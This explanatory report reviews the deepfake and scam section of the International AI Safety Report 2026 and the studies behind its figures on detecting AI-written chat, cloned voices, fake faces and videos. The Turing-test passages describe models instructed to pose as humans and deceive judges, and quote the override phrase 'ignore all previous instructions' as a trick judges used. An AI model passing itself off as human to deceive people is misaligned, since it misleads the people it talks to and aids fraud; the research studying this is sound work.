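# Deepfakes, scams and synthetic content in the International AI Safety Report 2026

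## What does the 2026 report say about deepfakes and scams?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of published research on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how people can limit that harm. Its second edition was published in February 2026 and has about 150 pages before the references. Section 2.1.1, "AI-generated content and criminal activity", takes up five of those pages and covers fraud, blackmail, sexual images of people who did not consent to them, and the growing difficulty of telling fake material from real.

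The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, drawing or speaking. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, though the report's glossary also includes depictions of events that never happened. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and making one requires a recording of that person's voice. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of someone, made or shared without their consent. This section mostly concerns the AI-generated kind.

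Whether a model is open-weight affects almost every countermeasure. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but it can do neither once the parameters are public.

### Who wrote it, and on what terms

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned the 2026 report and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to the February 2026 press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The press release came from the office of the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

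More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a team of just over 30 wrote it. According to its abstract (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated one member to an advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback on drafts but had no veto. Companies that build the AI tools it covers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed a draft, and the writers decided how to handle their comments.

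Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) synthesise published research, using evidence from before December 2025. They make no specific policy recommendations, so when they call watermarks "promising" they are not advising anyone to require them. They also cover only "emerging risks", which they define as risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Section 2.1.1 does not quite fit that definition, since many of the tools it describes are free or cheap and need no technical skill.

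### The contents of section 2.1.1

The section opens with harm to individuals, which Bengio and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- **Defamation:** someone makes and releases a fake that shows a person in a compromising situation, such as having sex or taking drugs, in order to ruin a reputation or push the person out of public life.
- **Psychological abuse:** the main purpose of the fake is to traumatise its subject, who is often a child.
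- **Fraud:** the fake helps a criminal get money, for instance by imitating a voice to authorise a payment.
- **Blackmail:** the criminal threatens to release a fake, typically an intimate image, unless the victim pays.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also describes identity theft, in which an impostor uses someone else's face or voice to get into a bank account or persuade a system administrator to reveal a password. It also mentions a concern among legal researchers that deepfakes will make recordings less reliable as evidence in court.

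The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes scams in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people sent smaller sums to impostors posing as relatives. It doesn't estimate how many people lose money this way, or how much. It does show a rising count of reported incidents, but it cautions that systematic data on frequency and severity is scarce.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers political persuasion in section 2.1.2, on manipulation of beliefs and behaviour, rather than in its section on deepfakes and scams. The two sections overlap, because 2.1.2 also covers criminals who use AI-written messages to persuade people to send money or sensitive information. A reader interested in scams needs both.

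The report gives more figures on sexual content than on any other kind, and relies on three sources for its scale: *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at the company Deeptrace; *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a UK survey by Sippy, Enock and colleagues; and *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), a ten-country survey by Umbach, Henry and colleagues. The report adds that the vast majority of nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, explicitly target women, and that sexual deepfakes are also used in abuse between partners. It cites the 2023 discovery of hundreds of child abuse images in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. Schools have also reported pupils using nudify apps on classmates, mostly girls. The report regards it as unclear how common either form of abuse is.

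Under "Updates", Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from real content since January 2025. They cite as evidence *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (2025), by Jones, Rathi and colleagues, and *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), by Barrington, Cooper and Farid. They add that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone.

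The claim is plausible, but the evidence supports it only loosely. The report quotes one result from each study without an earlier one for comparison, so these results can't show a trend. The same passage also cites *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues' review of 56 papers, which predates the change it is supposed to document. The only before-and-after evidence on realism is a set of four pictures that image generators made from the same prompt between March 2022 and November 2025. The later ones are far more realistic.

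According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, most of what researchers know about these harms comes from databases of reported incidents rather than studies of whole populations. Experts agree on little about how common AI-enabled extortion, sabotage, or AI-generated abuse images in schools are. Victims and institutions often don't report incidents because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.

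Countermeasures take up the rest, and Bengio and colleagues are lukewarm about most of them:

- **Detection software** looks for anomalies in images and video, with limited success.
- **Warning labels** have a modest effect. In *Do Content Warnings Help People Spot a Deepfake?* (2022), Lewis, Vu and colleagues found that a label roughly doubled viewers' accuracy and still left most of them fooled.
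- **Limits on the tools** include restricting access to vetted users and blocking harmful requests, which people can get around with open-weight models. The writers are more hopeful about removing sexual material from the data that developers train models on.
- **Watermarks** are machine-readable signals that a generator embeds in its output. Skilled people can remove them.
- **Origin records** work from the other side: a camera, say, signs authentic footage as it records.
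- **Logs of AI output** would let a checker compare a suspect item with everything a system has produced. They scale badly and raise privacy problems.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 proposes combining several of these so that one covers for the failures of another. A chapter on societal resilience, near the end of the report, lists media-literacy teaching, systems for issuing corrections, and legal liability for people who make or spread undisclosed fakes. The chapter acknowledges that there is little concrete evidence on whether such measures work against AI harms.

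Policymakers face much the same difficulties: poor statistics, fakes that nobody can trace to a maker, and generators that improve faster than the tools for catching them. On the last point, the report cites *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), in which Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes in actual circulation. The report adds that detection cannot prevent all of the harm, because some content, above all sexual imagery of children, is harmful even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

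### The headline figures and their age

Seven figures carry most of the section's quantitative weight.

| Figure | What Bengio and colleagues attach it to | Source | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | How often people took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o model for a human's, after a five-minute conversation | Jones and colleagues | 2025 |
| 80% | How often listeners took a voice clone for the real speaker | Barrington and colleagues | 2025 |
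| 96% | Share of deepfake videos online that are pornographic | Ajder and colleagues | 2019 |
| 15% | UK adults who report having seen deepfake pornographic images | Sippy and colleagues | 2024 |
| 2.2% | People in a ten-country survey who said someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them | Umbach and colleagues | 2024 |
| 10.7% to 21.6% | Accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos, without and with a warning label | Lewis and colleagues | 2022 |
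| "about 50% worse" | Performance of detectors on real-world deepfakes, compared with the usual test sets | Chandra and colleagues | 2025 |

The table lists the studies the report cites. Whether each one supports the claim it is cited for depends on who took part, what they saw or heard, and what the researchers measured.

The age of the evidence is one reason to treat it with care. The 96% figure comes from 2019, six years before the report's evidence cut-off and more than two years before the oldest image generator in the report's set of pictures. The summary box at the start of section 2.1.1 still introduces the figure in the present tense with "Studies show", while the body of the section has "One study estimated". The test of warning labels dates from 2022. Even the 2025 papers use somewhat older material. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that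 circulated that year.

Of the seven figures, two concern how well people recognise fakes, three concern sexual imagery, and two concern countermeasures. None measures fraud, which is a large gap in a section with "criminal activity" in its title. Readers therefore cannot use these figures to estimate the scale of AI-enabled scams.

Cameron Jones, who led the study of AI-written chat, belongs to the report's writing group, and Helen Margetts, who co-authored the UK survey, is one of its senior advisers. Such overlap is common in expert syntheses and isn't a sign of bad faith, but it is another reason to read the studies themselves.

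### Before and after the 2026 report

The 2026 report kept synthetic content but dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered. The dates in the table give a rough idea of how much the evidence changed between editions. Four of the seven figures, including all three on sexual deepfakes, rest on sources that were already out when the 2025 report appeared. The newer figures concern recognition by people and by software. The 2026 report also does not seem to treat deepfakes and scams as one of the year's main stories. It opens with a list of seven key developments since the previous edition, which includes cyberattacks and biological weapons but not deepfakes or scams.

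Interim updates do not change what the 2026 report says about deepfakes and scams. Both "key updates" to the 2025 report came before it, and no similar update seems to have followed it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explaining that the field moves too quickly for a yearly document. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update*, on technical safeguards and risk management, was published on 25 November 2025.

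In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covered some of the same topics. The General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in 2025. Its report does not repeat or revise any of the seven figures. Agreement between the two reports would be weak independent confirmation, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and its members cite the International AI Safety Report several times. The panel says very little about scams. It lists fraud among possible misuses and gives one hypothetical example, a scam in East Africa run through mobile-money services in local languages.

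The panel adds three numbers on sexual imagery. The first is that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women. The 96% figure describes what the videos contain rather than whom they depict, so the 99% does not update it. The wording of the 99% claim also deserves some suspicion, because elsewhere in the document the panel claims only that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake *pornography*. The other two numbers concern children. The panel reports that people have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexualised deepfakes, and that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025.

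The United Nations panel lists AI and child safety among possible subjects for a separate brief. It has released a preliminary report, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

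## Can people tell AI-written chat from a human's?

The 2026 report's figure of 77% comes from a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way of asking whether machines can match human intelligence. In its simplest version, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and then says whether the partner is a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using this version, with conversations of up to five minutes. The pass rate is the share of verdicts in which judges called a given kind of partner human. In the second experiment, it was 77% for GPT-4o and 71% for real people.

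The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), an article about the 2026 report, states that 77% of participants misidentified text generated by ChatGPT as human-written. It omits that they were chatting live with a model the researchers had instructed to pass for a person, so readers would probably picture them looking over ordinary ChatGPT output. Participants also mistook real people for machines 29% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the model (23%).

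### The experiments behind the figure

Jones and Bergen (2024) described the first experiment in an earlier version of the paper, under the same title. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and some of them played the human partners. After exclusions, 402 judges remained, and each held one conversation and gave one verdict. About 100 judges met each type of partner: a person, OpenAI's GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had taken even ELIZA for a person, a high pass rate for GPT-4 might only have meant that they were gullible or weren't paying attention.

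The screen looked like an ordinary messaging app, and the researchers delayed the models' replies to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type. They also told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in plain English, to act like a casual, slightly cheeky young person who sends very short messages, uses a little slang, misspells words and is bad at maths. They gave the models recent news because their training had ended before the experiment began.

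The 2024 persona is a light revision of a prompt from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023). That prompt had the highest pass rate, 49.7%, of the many tried in a public online test. The 2024 results therefore describe a model that someone has worked to make seem human, rather than a chatbot with its usual manner.

Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its conversations, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Because GPT-4 had only 100 conversations, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 63%. The paper's title is based on that range including 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. But judges called real people human significantly more often than GPT-4, so as a group they did tell the two apart a little.

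Most judges simply made conversation. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 36% of the conversations, questions about opinions, humour or experiences in 25%, and tests of knowledge or reasoning in only 13%. When judges explained their verdicts, the most common reasons (43%) concerned style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone. The persona suited these judges well because it changed those features of style.

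The 77% comes from the second experiment, whose design three of the same researchers describe in a companion paper, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025). In it, 111 undergraduates took turns as judge and partner in 616 conversations, 395 with an AI and 221 with another student. Each student gave five or six verdicts on average. GPT-4o was tested with nine prompts, and the 77% applies to only one, the persona from the first experiment. Across all the AI partners, including ELIZA, judges were right 60% of the time.

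No student met the same AI partner twice, so the 77% is based on at most 111 verdicts, with no more than one from each student. In that respect, "77% of participants" is a smaller error than it looks. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, and the model's six-point lead over real people could easily be luck. The mix of partners could also have raised both the 77% and the 71%. Almost two-thirds of the conversations were with an AI, so a student who assumed an even split would have said "human" too often.

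### Separating skill from habit

A pass rate mixes two things: how well judges can tell people from machines, and how readily they say "human" whatever they see. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is judging a person to be human, and a false alarm is judging the AI to be human. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who labels people and machines "human" equally often gets a d′ of zero, whether that is 10% of the time or 90%. A negative d′ means judges called the machine human more often than they called real people human.

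For GPT-4o, the hit rate of 71% converts to 0.55 and the false-alarm rate of 77% to 0.74, so d′ is 0.55 − 0.74 = −0.19. The table gives the same calculation for each main AI partner, and the accuracy judges would have had if half their partners had been human and half AI.

| AI partner | Judges called the AI human | Judges called real people human | d′ | Accuracy with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
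| GPT-4o with persona (students) | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 47% |
| GPT-4 with persona (Prolific) | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with persona (Prolific) | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 58.5% |
| ELIZA (Prolific) | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 72.5% |

The 77% means little without the 71% beside it. Suppose the students had called real people human 95% of the time. The pass rate for GPT-4o would still be 77%, but d′ would be 0.91 and accuracy 59%, and the sensible conclusion would be that students can often spot the machine but give strangers the benefit of the doubt. What the students actually showed was no measurable ability to tell this version of GPT-4o from one another. (Given the sample, −0.19 isn't reliably different from zero.)

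The table also contains a rough before-and-after comparison, which the 2026 report lacks. The same persona gave a d′ of 0.34 with GPT-4 and −0.19 with GPT-4o. The judges came from different groups, though, and GPT-4o was already public in 2024, so this can't show that AI text became harder to recognise after January 2025.

### A harder test, with a human for comparison

In the two-player game, a judge who calls everybody human helps the machine to pass. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) avoids this problem by using Turing's original design. The judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick which one is human. This gives the judge a real person to compare the machine with, and a general leaning towards "human" no longer affects the result. If judges pick correctly 50% of the time, they cannot tell the two apart.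 In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. The persona was again a young person who uses slang, this time an introvert who knows internet culture. Models without the persona still got a short instruction to convince the judge they were human, and the same sort of background information.

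| Partner | Students chose it as the human | Prolific judges chose it as the human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

This is much better evidence than the 77% figure. Judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human in almost three out of four games, in both of two separate groups. LLaMa-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, was picked about as often as the humans.

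Without the persona, the share of conversations in which GPT-4.5 was judged human fell from 73% to 36%, and GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's own article on the study, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, which means someone has to work it out for them. Jones thinks this isn't hard, and once a persona works, anyone can copy it.

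According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than an actual person does. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen add that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

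The three-party results give some support to the 2026 report's claim that AI text has become harder to recognise. The same judges assessed GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, and GPT-4o under the same rules, with neither model given a persona. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time. This covers only two models from one company, but the comparison is direct.

Because five minutes gives judges little time to spot a machine, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, exchanging nearly three times as many messages as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and won 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Judges still couldn't tell GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1 from a person.

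The drop from 73% to 59% can't be put down to extra time, because the model changed as well. LLaMa-3.1, a fairer comparison, won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific judges and 56% of the longer ones. That gap might be chance, but judges in the five-minute games were also more accurate against LLaMa-3.1 when the conversation ran longer. More time may help judges somewhat, but clearly not enough.

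### Does experience help in conversation?

In the 2023 test, participants who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, as were those who had played more games, but neither pattern has held up well. In the 2024 experiment, judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate than the rest. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowledge or chatbot use in either the long or the short three-party games.

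Advice on how to question a chat partner is just as hard to give. In the three-party test, the most accurate judges were those who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for breaking a chatbot out of its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful in this test, but in the first experiment, judges who asked them were right 75% of the time, well above the average.

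Only the students had an advantage: they were better than Prolific judges at picking out the human against every model. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge helped, since students could ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

### Reading someone else's conversation

People also read chats they take no part in, such as those under a social media post or forwarded by a friend. Researchers study this with a displaced Turing test, in which a new judge reads the transcript of an earlier Turing test and tries to tell human from AI.

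*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the first such test, found that readers were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations. But the two groups came from different populations, which might account for the whole gap. Rathi, Bergen and Jones removed this problem in 2025 by drawing both groups from the same pool of students at the same time. Fifty students each read 50 transcripts from the experiment that produced the 77% figure.

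The gap mostly disappeared, with readers right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers called GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it had the persona, and real students 73% of the time, which gives a d′ of −0.38. When GPT-4o had only a minimal instruction to seem human, they called it human 30% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.14. This comparison is the clearest measurement of the persona's effect on GPT-4o because the model, the readers and the task stayed the same.

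Showing a suspicious chat to a friend probably won't reveal whether a machine wrote it. Readers agreed with the original judge in 68% of cases and were no more accurate. They also didn't improve over the 50 transcripts, but nobody told them which verdicts were right, so practice with feedback might work better.

### Articles, essays and reviews

Longer texts give readers more evidence to judge by, and experience seems to help them use it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles in English, each under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half using the same headlines. The readers had to label each article as human-written or AI-written, mark the passages that led them to that label, and explain their decision in a paragraph.

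Russell and colleagues began with five people. Four did not use language models for writing, and they did about as well as someone guessing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, and they were still confident in their answers. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got nearly everything right. The researchers then hired four more people with a similar background, and all four did well. On this first batch of articles, the five experienced readers caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Their d′ was above 3, compared with roughly 0.1 for the inexperienced readers.

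The five then read 240 more articles, including some from other models and some that the researchers had disguised. One batch was paraphrased, and for another the researchers instructed OpenAI's o1-pro model to sound human. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

Individual experienced readers were useful but less reliable than the panel of five, which had a near-perfect record. One reader caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, because that reader trusted an informal tone too much. Another mistook 30% of the human articles in one batch for AI-written ones.

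These readers relied on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced readers often mistook any fancy word for a sign of AI and expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, although humans make more.

Length is one likely reason experience helped so much here and not at all in the chat experiments. An article has room for habits to show, while a chat message in the Turing tests had at most 300 characters. The kind of experience also differs. Jones and Bergen asked people how often they used chatbots for any purpose, while Russell and colleagues' experts worked with AI-written prose and edited it. A panel of such experts might also do well in a Turing test, but Jones and Bergen haven't tried this and list tests with experts, and with training, as future work. All the evidence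 that expertise helps comes from nine readers and models from 2024.

Studies mostly find that readers without that background are poor at recognizing AI text. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that people could not distinguish fake product reviews by language models from real ones. A review of such experiments, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), covers several in which professionals judged texts from their own field. University lecturers who read academic passages in German correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones (a d′ of about 0.5). Surgeons could not tell which personal statements in applications for specialist training were AI-written, and running coaches often failed to tell AI-written training plans from human ones.

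The running study had only six judges and the surgery study eight, so they may have found no difference because they had too few judges to detect one. The lecturers' result comes from a larger group and is probably a better guide to what an educated reader can do. The lecturers did slightly better than guessing, but not nearly well enough to be useful.

Software has improved faster than people at recognising AI-written text. When Rathi, Bergen and Jones used GPT-4o as a judge, it was right about only 49% of the chat transcripts. Frontier models now recognise AI-written prose about as well as specialised detectors do, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

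### What carries over to scam messages

None of these experiments used a scam. The live chats come closest, and Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their results probably understate the danger, because the judges knew they might be talking to a machine and their only task was to detect it. Someone who gets a message from a stranger, or apparently from a bank, usually isn't wondering about that. This seems right as far as recognising AI goes.

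It is less clear that the results understate the danger of fraud. The models in these tests only had to chat pleasantly for a few minutes. A fraudster eventually has to ask for money or a password, and that request can raise suspicion however human the writer seems. The experiments can't show how often people would comply, because they measured whether participants believed they were chatting with a human, and the participants had nothing to lose.

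Recognising a machine is also a poor way to detect fraud, because fraudsters can be human and many honest companies use chatbots to answer customers. The main consequence of the Turing test results is probably that criminals can use AI for conversations that once needed a person, without the victim noticing. Keeping up a long relationship, as in romance fraud, would be a harder test, since the longest conversations in these studies lasted 15 minutes.

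The old advice to treat bad spelling as a warning sign looks worse after these studies. A model can write without mistakes, so a clean message isn't evidence either way. It can also make mistakes on request, and in the chat experiments these mistakes helped it pass for a person.

Judges who were on their guard still accepted most of the personas and rejected around three in ten of the real people. If d′, the measure of how well people can tell the two apart, is close to zero, a more suspicious person rejects more machines and, in about equal measure, more humans, including the bank employee or the relative who really is in trouble.

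Scam emails fall somewhere between the chats and the articles. They tend to be shorter than a magazine feature, but many use the polished, formal prose that Russell and colleagues' experts were good at spotting. It is unknown whether those experts would catch a three-line delivery notice, and few recipients have their training. The studies are even less informative about impersonation of a particular person, because the judges in the Turing tests were talking to strangers and didn't know how their partners normally write. A parent who gets a message claiming to be from their daughter knows how she writes, though a criminal with her old messages could give them to a model to copy.

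## Can people recognise cloned voices, fake faces and fake videos?

The 2026 report suggests that hearing a caller's voice gives little protection against impersonation, because listeners took a voice clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. That figure comes from one of the two main experiments in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). For both experiments, the researchers cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with a cheap commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using each person's recorded answers to two prompts. The clips played to listeners lasted about five seconds on average.

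### The same person, or a real person?

In the identity task, 304 listeners, who were not told that AI was involved, heard two clips with different wording and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 100% of the time. When one clip was a clone of that speaker, the median was 83%. It was only 11% for pairs of real people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply answering "same person" every time. While 59% of listeners accepted every pair of real clips from one speaker, only 27% accepted every pair of a speaker and a clone.

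In the naturalness task, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether the voice was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Those averages give a d′, the measure of how well judges separate real from fake, of about 0.7, which is clearly better than chance but well short of reliable. About 39% of the clones passed as real, so quoting the 80% as the share of AI voices that people mistake for human ones roughly doubles the correct figure.

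A scam call is more like the identity task, because someone who hears a grandson in trouble wonders whether it is really him and may never think of AI. But the listeners were comparing strangers after a few seconds of speech, while a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years. She may also be frightened or listening over a bad line. Barrington and colleagues didn't test people who knew the speaker, so it is unclear whether relatives would do better or worse.

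Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge as real or fake. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. Unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the follow-up can't separate the effect of length from that of scripting. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep a caller talking. That seems sensible for someone who already suspects AI, but listeners in the identity task answered "same person" more often when the clips were longer, so a long chat might reassure a victim who is only wondering who is calling.

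### Harder tests with cleaner recordings

Every listener in the naturalness task correctly judged the same six recordings, all of which were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) removed such noises from all their clips, both human and AI. Their 50 listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. The listeners' ability to tell the two apart (d′ = 0.10) was not statistically different from zero.

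Another 50 people heard the same human recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which don't imitate anyone. They did much better, calling 41% of the AI voices and 81% of the real ones human (d′ 1.30). But impersonation needs a clone, which is harder to detect. The cleaning probably explains why Lavan and colleagues' listeners did so much worse on clones than those in the naturalness task. Real callers breathe and hesitate, so the naturalness task may be closer to everyday listening.

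In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge whether 40 faces and 40 voices were real or synthetic. Half of each were synthetic. Participants correctly judged 65.5% of the faces (d′ 0.85) and 54.0% of the voices (d′ 0.20). The study reused Lavan and colleagues' voice clips, so its voice result is a partial replication with new listeners.

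People's scores on judging faces explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores on voices, and the link narrowly missed statistical significance. Confidence was much more consistent than skill, and people who felt sure about faces also tended to feel sure about voices. Ivory and colleagues measured how well confidence predicted a right answer on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The result was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, so how sure listeners felt about a voice did not indicate whether they were right.

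The evidence for advice on what to listen for is also weak. Ivory and colleagues found that participants who said they relied on breathing were slightly more accurate, even though Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from these clips. Ivory and colleagues tested eight such cues, so this result could easily be due to chance. Barrington and colleagues think that breaths may mislead listeners. They also found that background noise, which many listeners mentioned, did not generally help.

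The best evidence on how people's ability to recognise fake voices has changed over time comes from an online game. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 version of the game with newer fakes. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about real speech and the output of 138 voice systems. They identified 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in 2021, and recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%.

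Players got worse at telling real speech from fake, with their d′ falling from about 1.2 to 0.9. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have only become more suspicious, but suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes than before, and they caught slightly fewer. The decline supports the 2026 report's claim that fakes have become harder to recognise, although the comparison covers about five years rather than the period since January 2025. The comparison may understate the change for the tools that matter most, because players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services.

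### Faces and other still images

The 2026 report cites *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, for the claim that people do no better than chance. This review pools 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall, with about 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images.

"Chance level" here means only that the average wasn't significantly above 50%. An earlier version of the review, *As good as chance*, gives a range of uncertainty for audio of 38% to 83%, based on eight results, which is compatible with both guessing and fairly good performance. The review is much stronger evidence that studies disagree than that people can't tell. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025), a review of 40 studies by Somoray and colleagues, similarly found that accuracy varied widely, partly with the quality of the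 fake and how familiar viewers were with the person in it.

How well people recognise fakes depends heavily on which fakes they are shown. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared students with detection software. In the first study, 2,203 students judged 200 faces each. They correctly identified 31% of the fakes and 67% of the real photographs, for an overall accuracy of 49%, while the better of two programs was 97% accurate. With videos, 1,901 students were 63% accurate and outperformed the better program, which was 49% accurate because it called most real videos fake.

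These results were published recently but are based on older fakes. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, an image generator several years old, and the videos from a collection released in 2020. Newer fakes aren't always harder to recognise. Ivory and colleagues took their real faces from the same photo collection but made their fake ones with Adobe Firefly, a more recent generator, and their participants did much better, possibly because StyleGAN2 was trained on that collection of faces, while Firefly makes pictures of anything.

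Researchers have studied pictures without people less often. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 German-speaking adults photographs and AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Some described newer images as "too perfect", but this clue is hard to use because professional photographs can look that way too.

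### Videos from current generators

Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Half the clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly classified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, for a sensitivity (d′) of 0.66.

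Participants' average predicted score was almost the same as their average actual score, but most individuals judged their own performance poorly. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People who used AI tools more often performed better, but they also overestimated themselves more.

The way a model makes a video affects how convincing it is. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips. Viewers identified 79% of the clips animated from a still picture as AI-made, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

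In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test. They used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to imitate real footage of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched muted five-second clips. They correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips.

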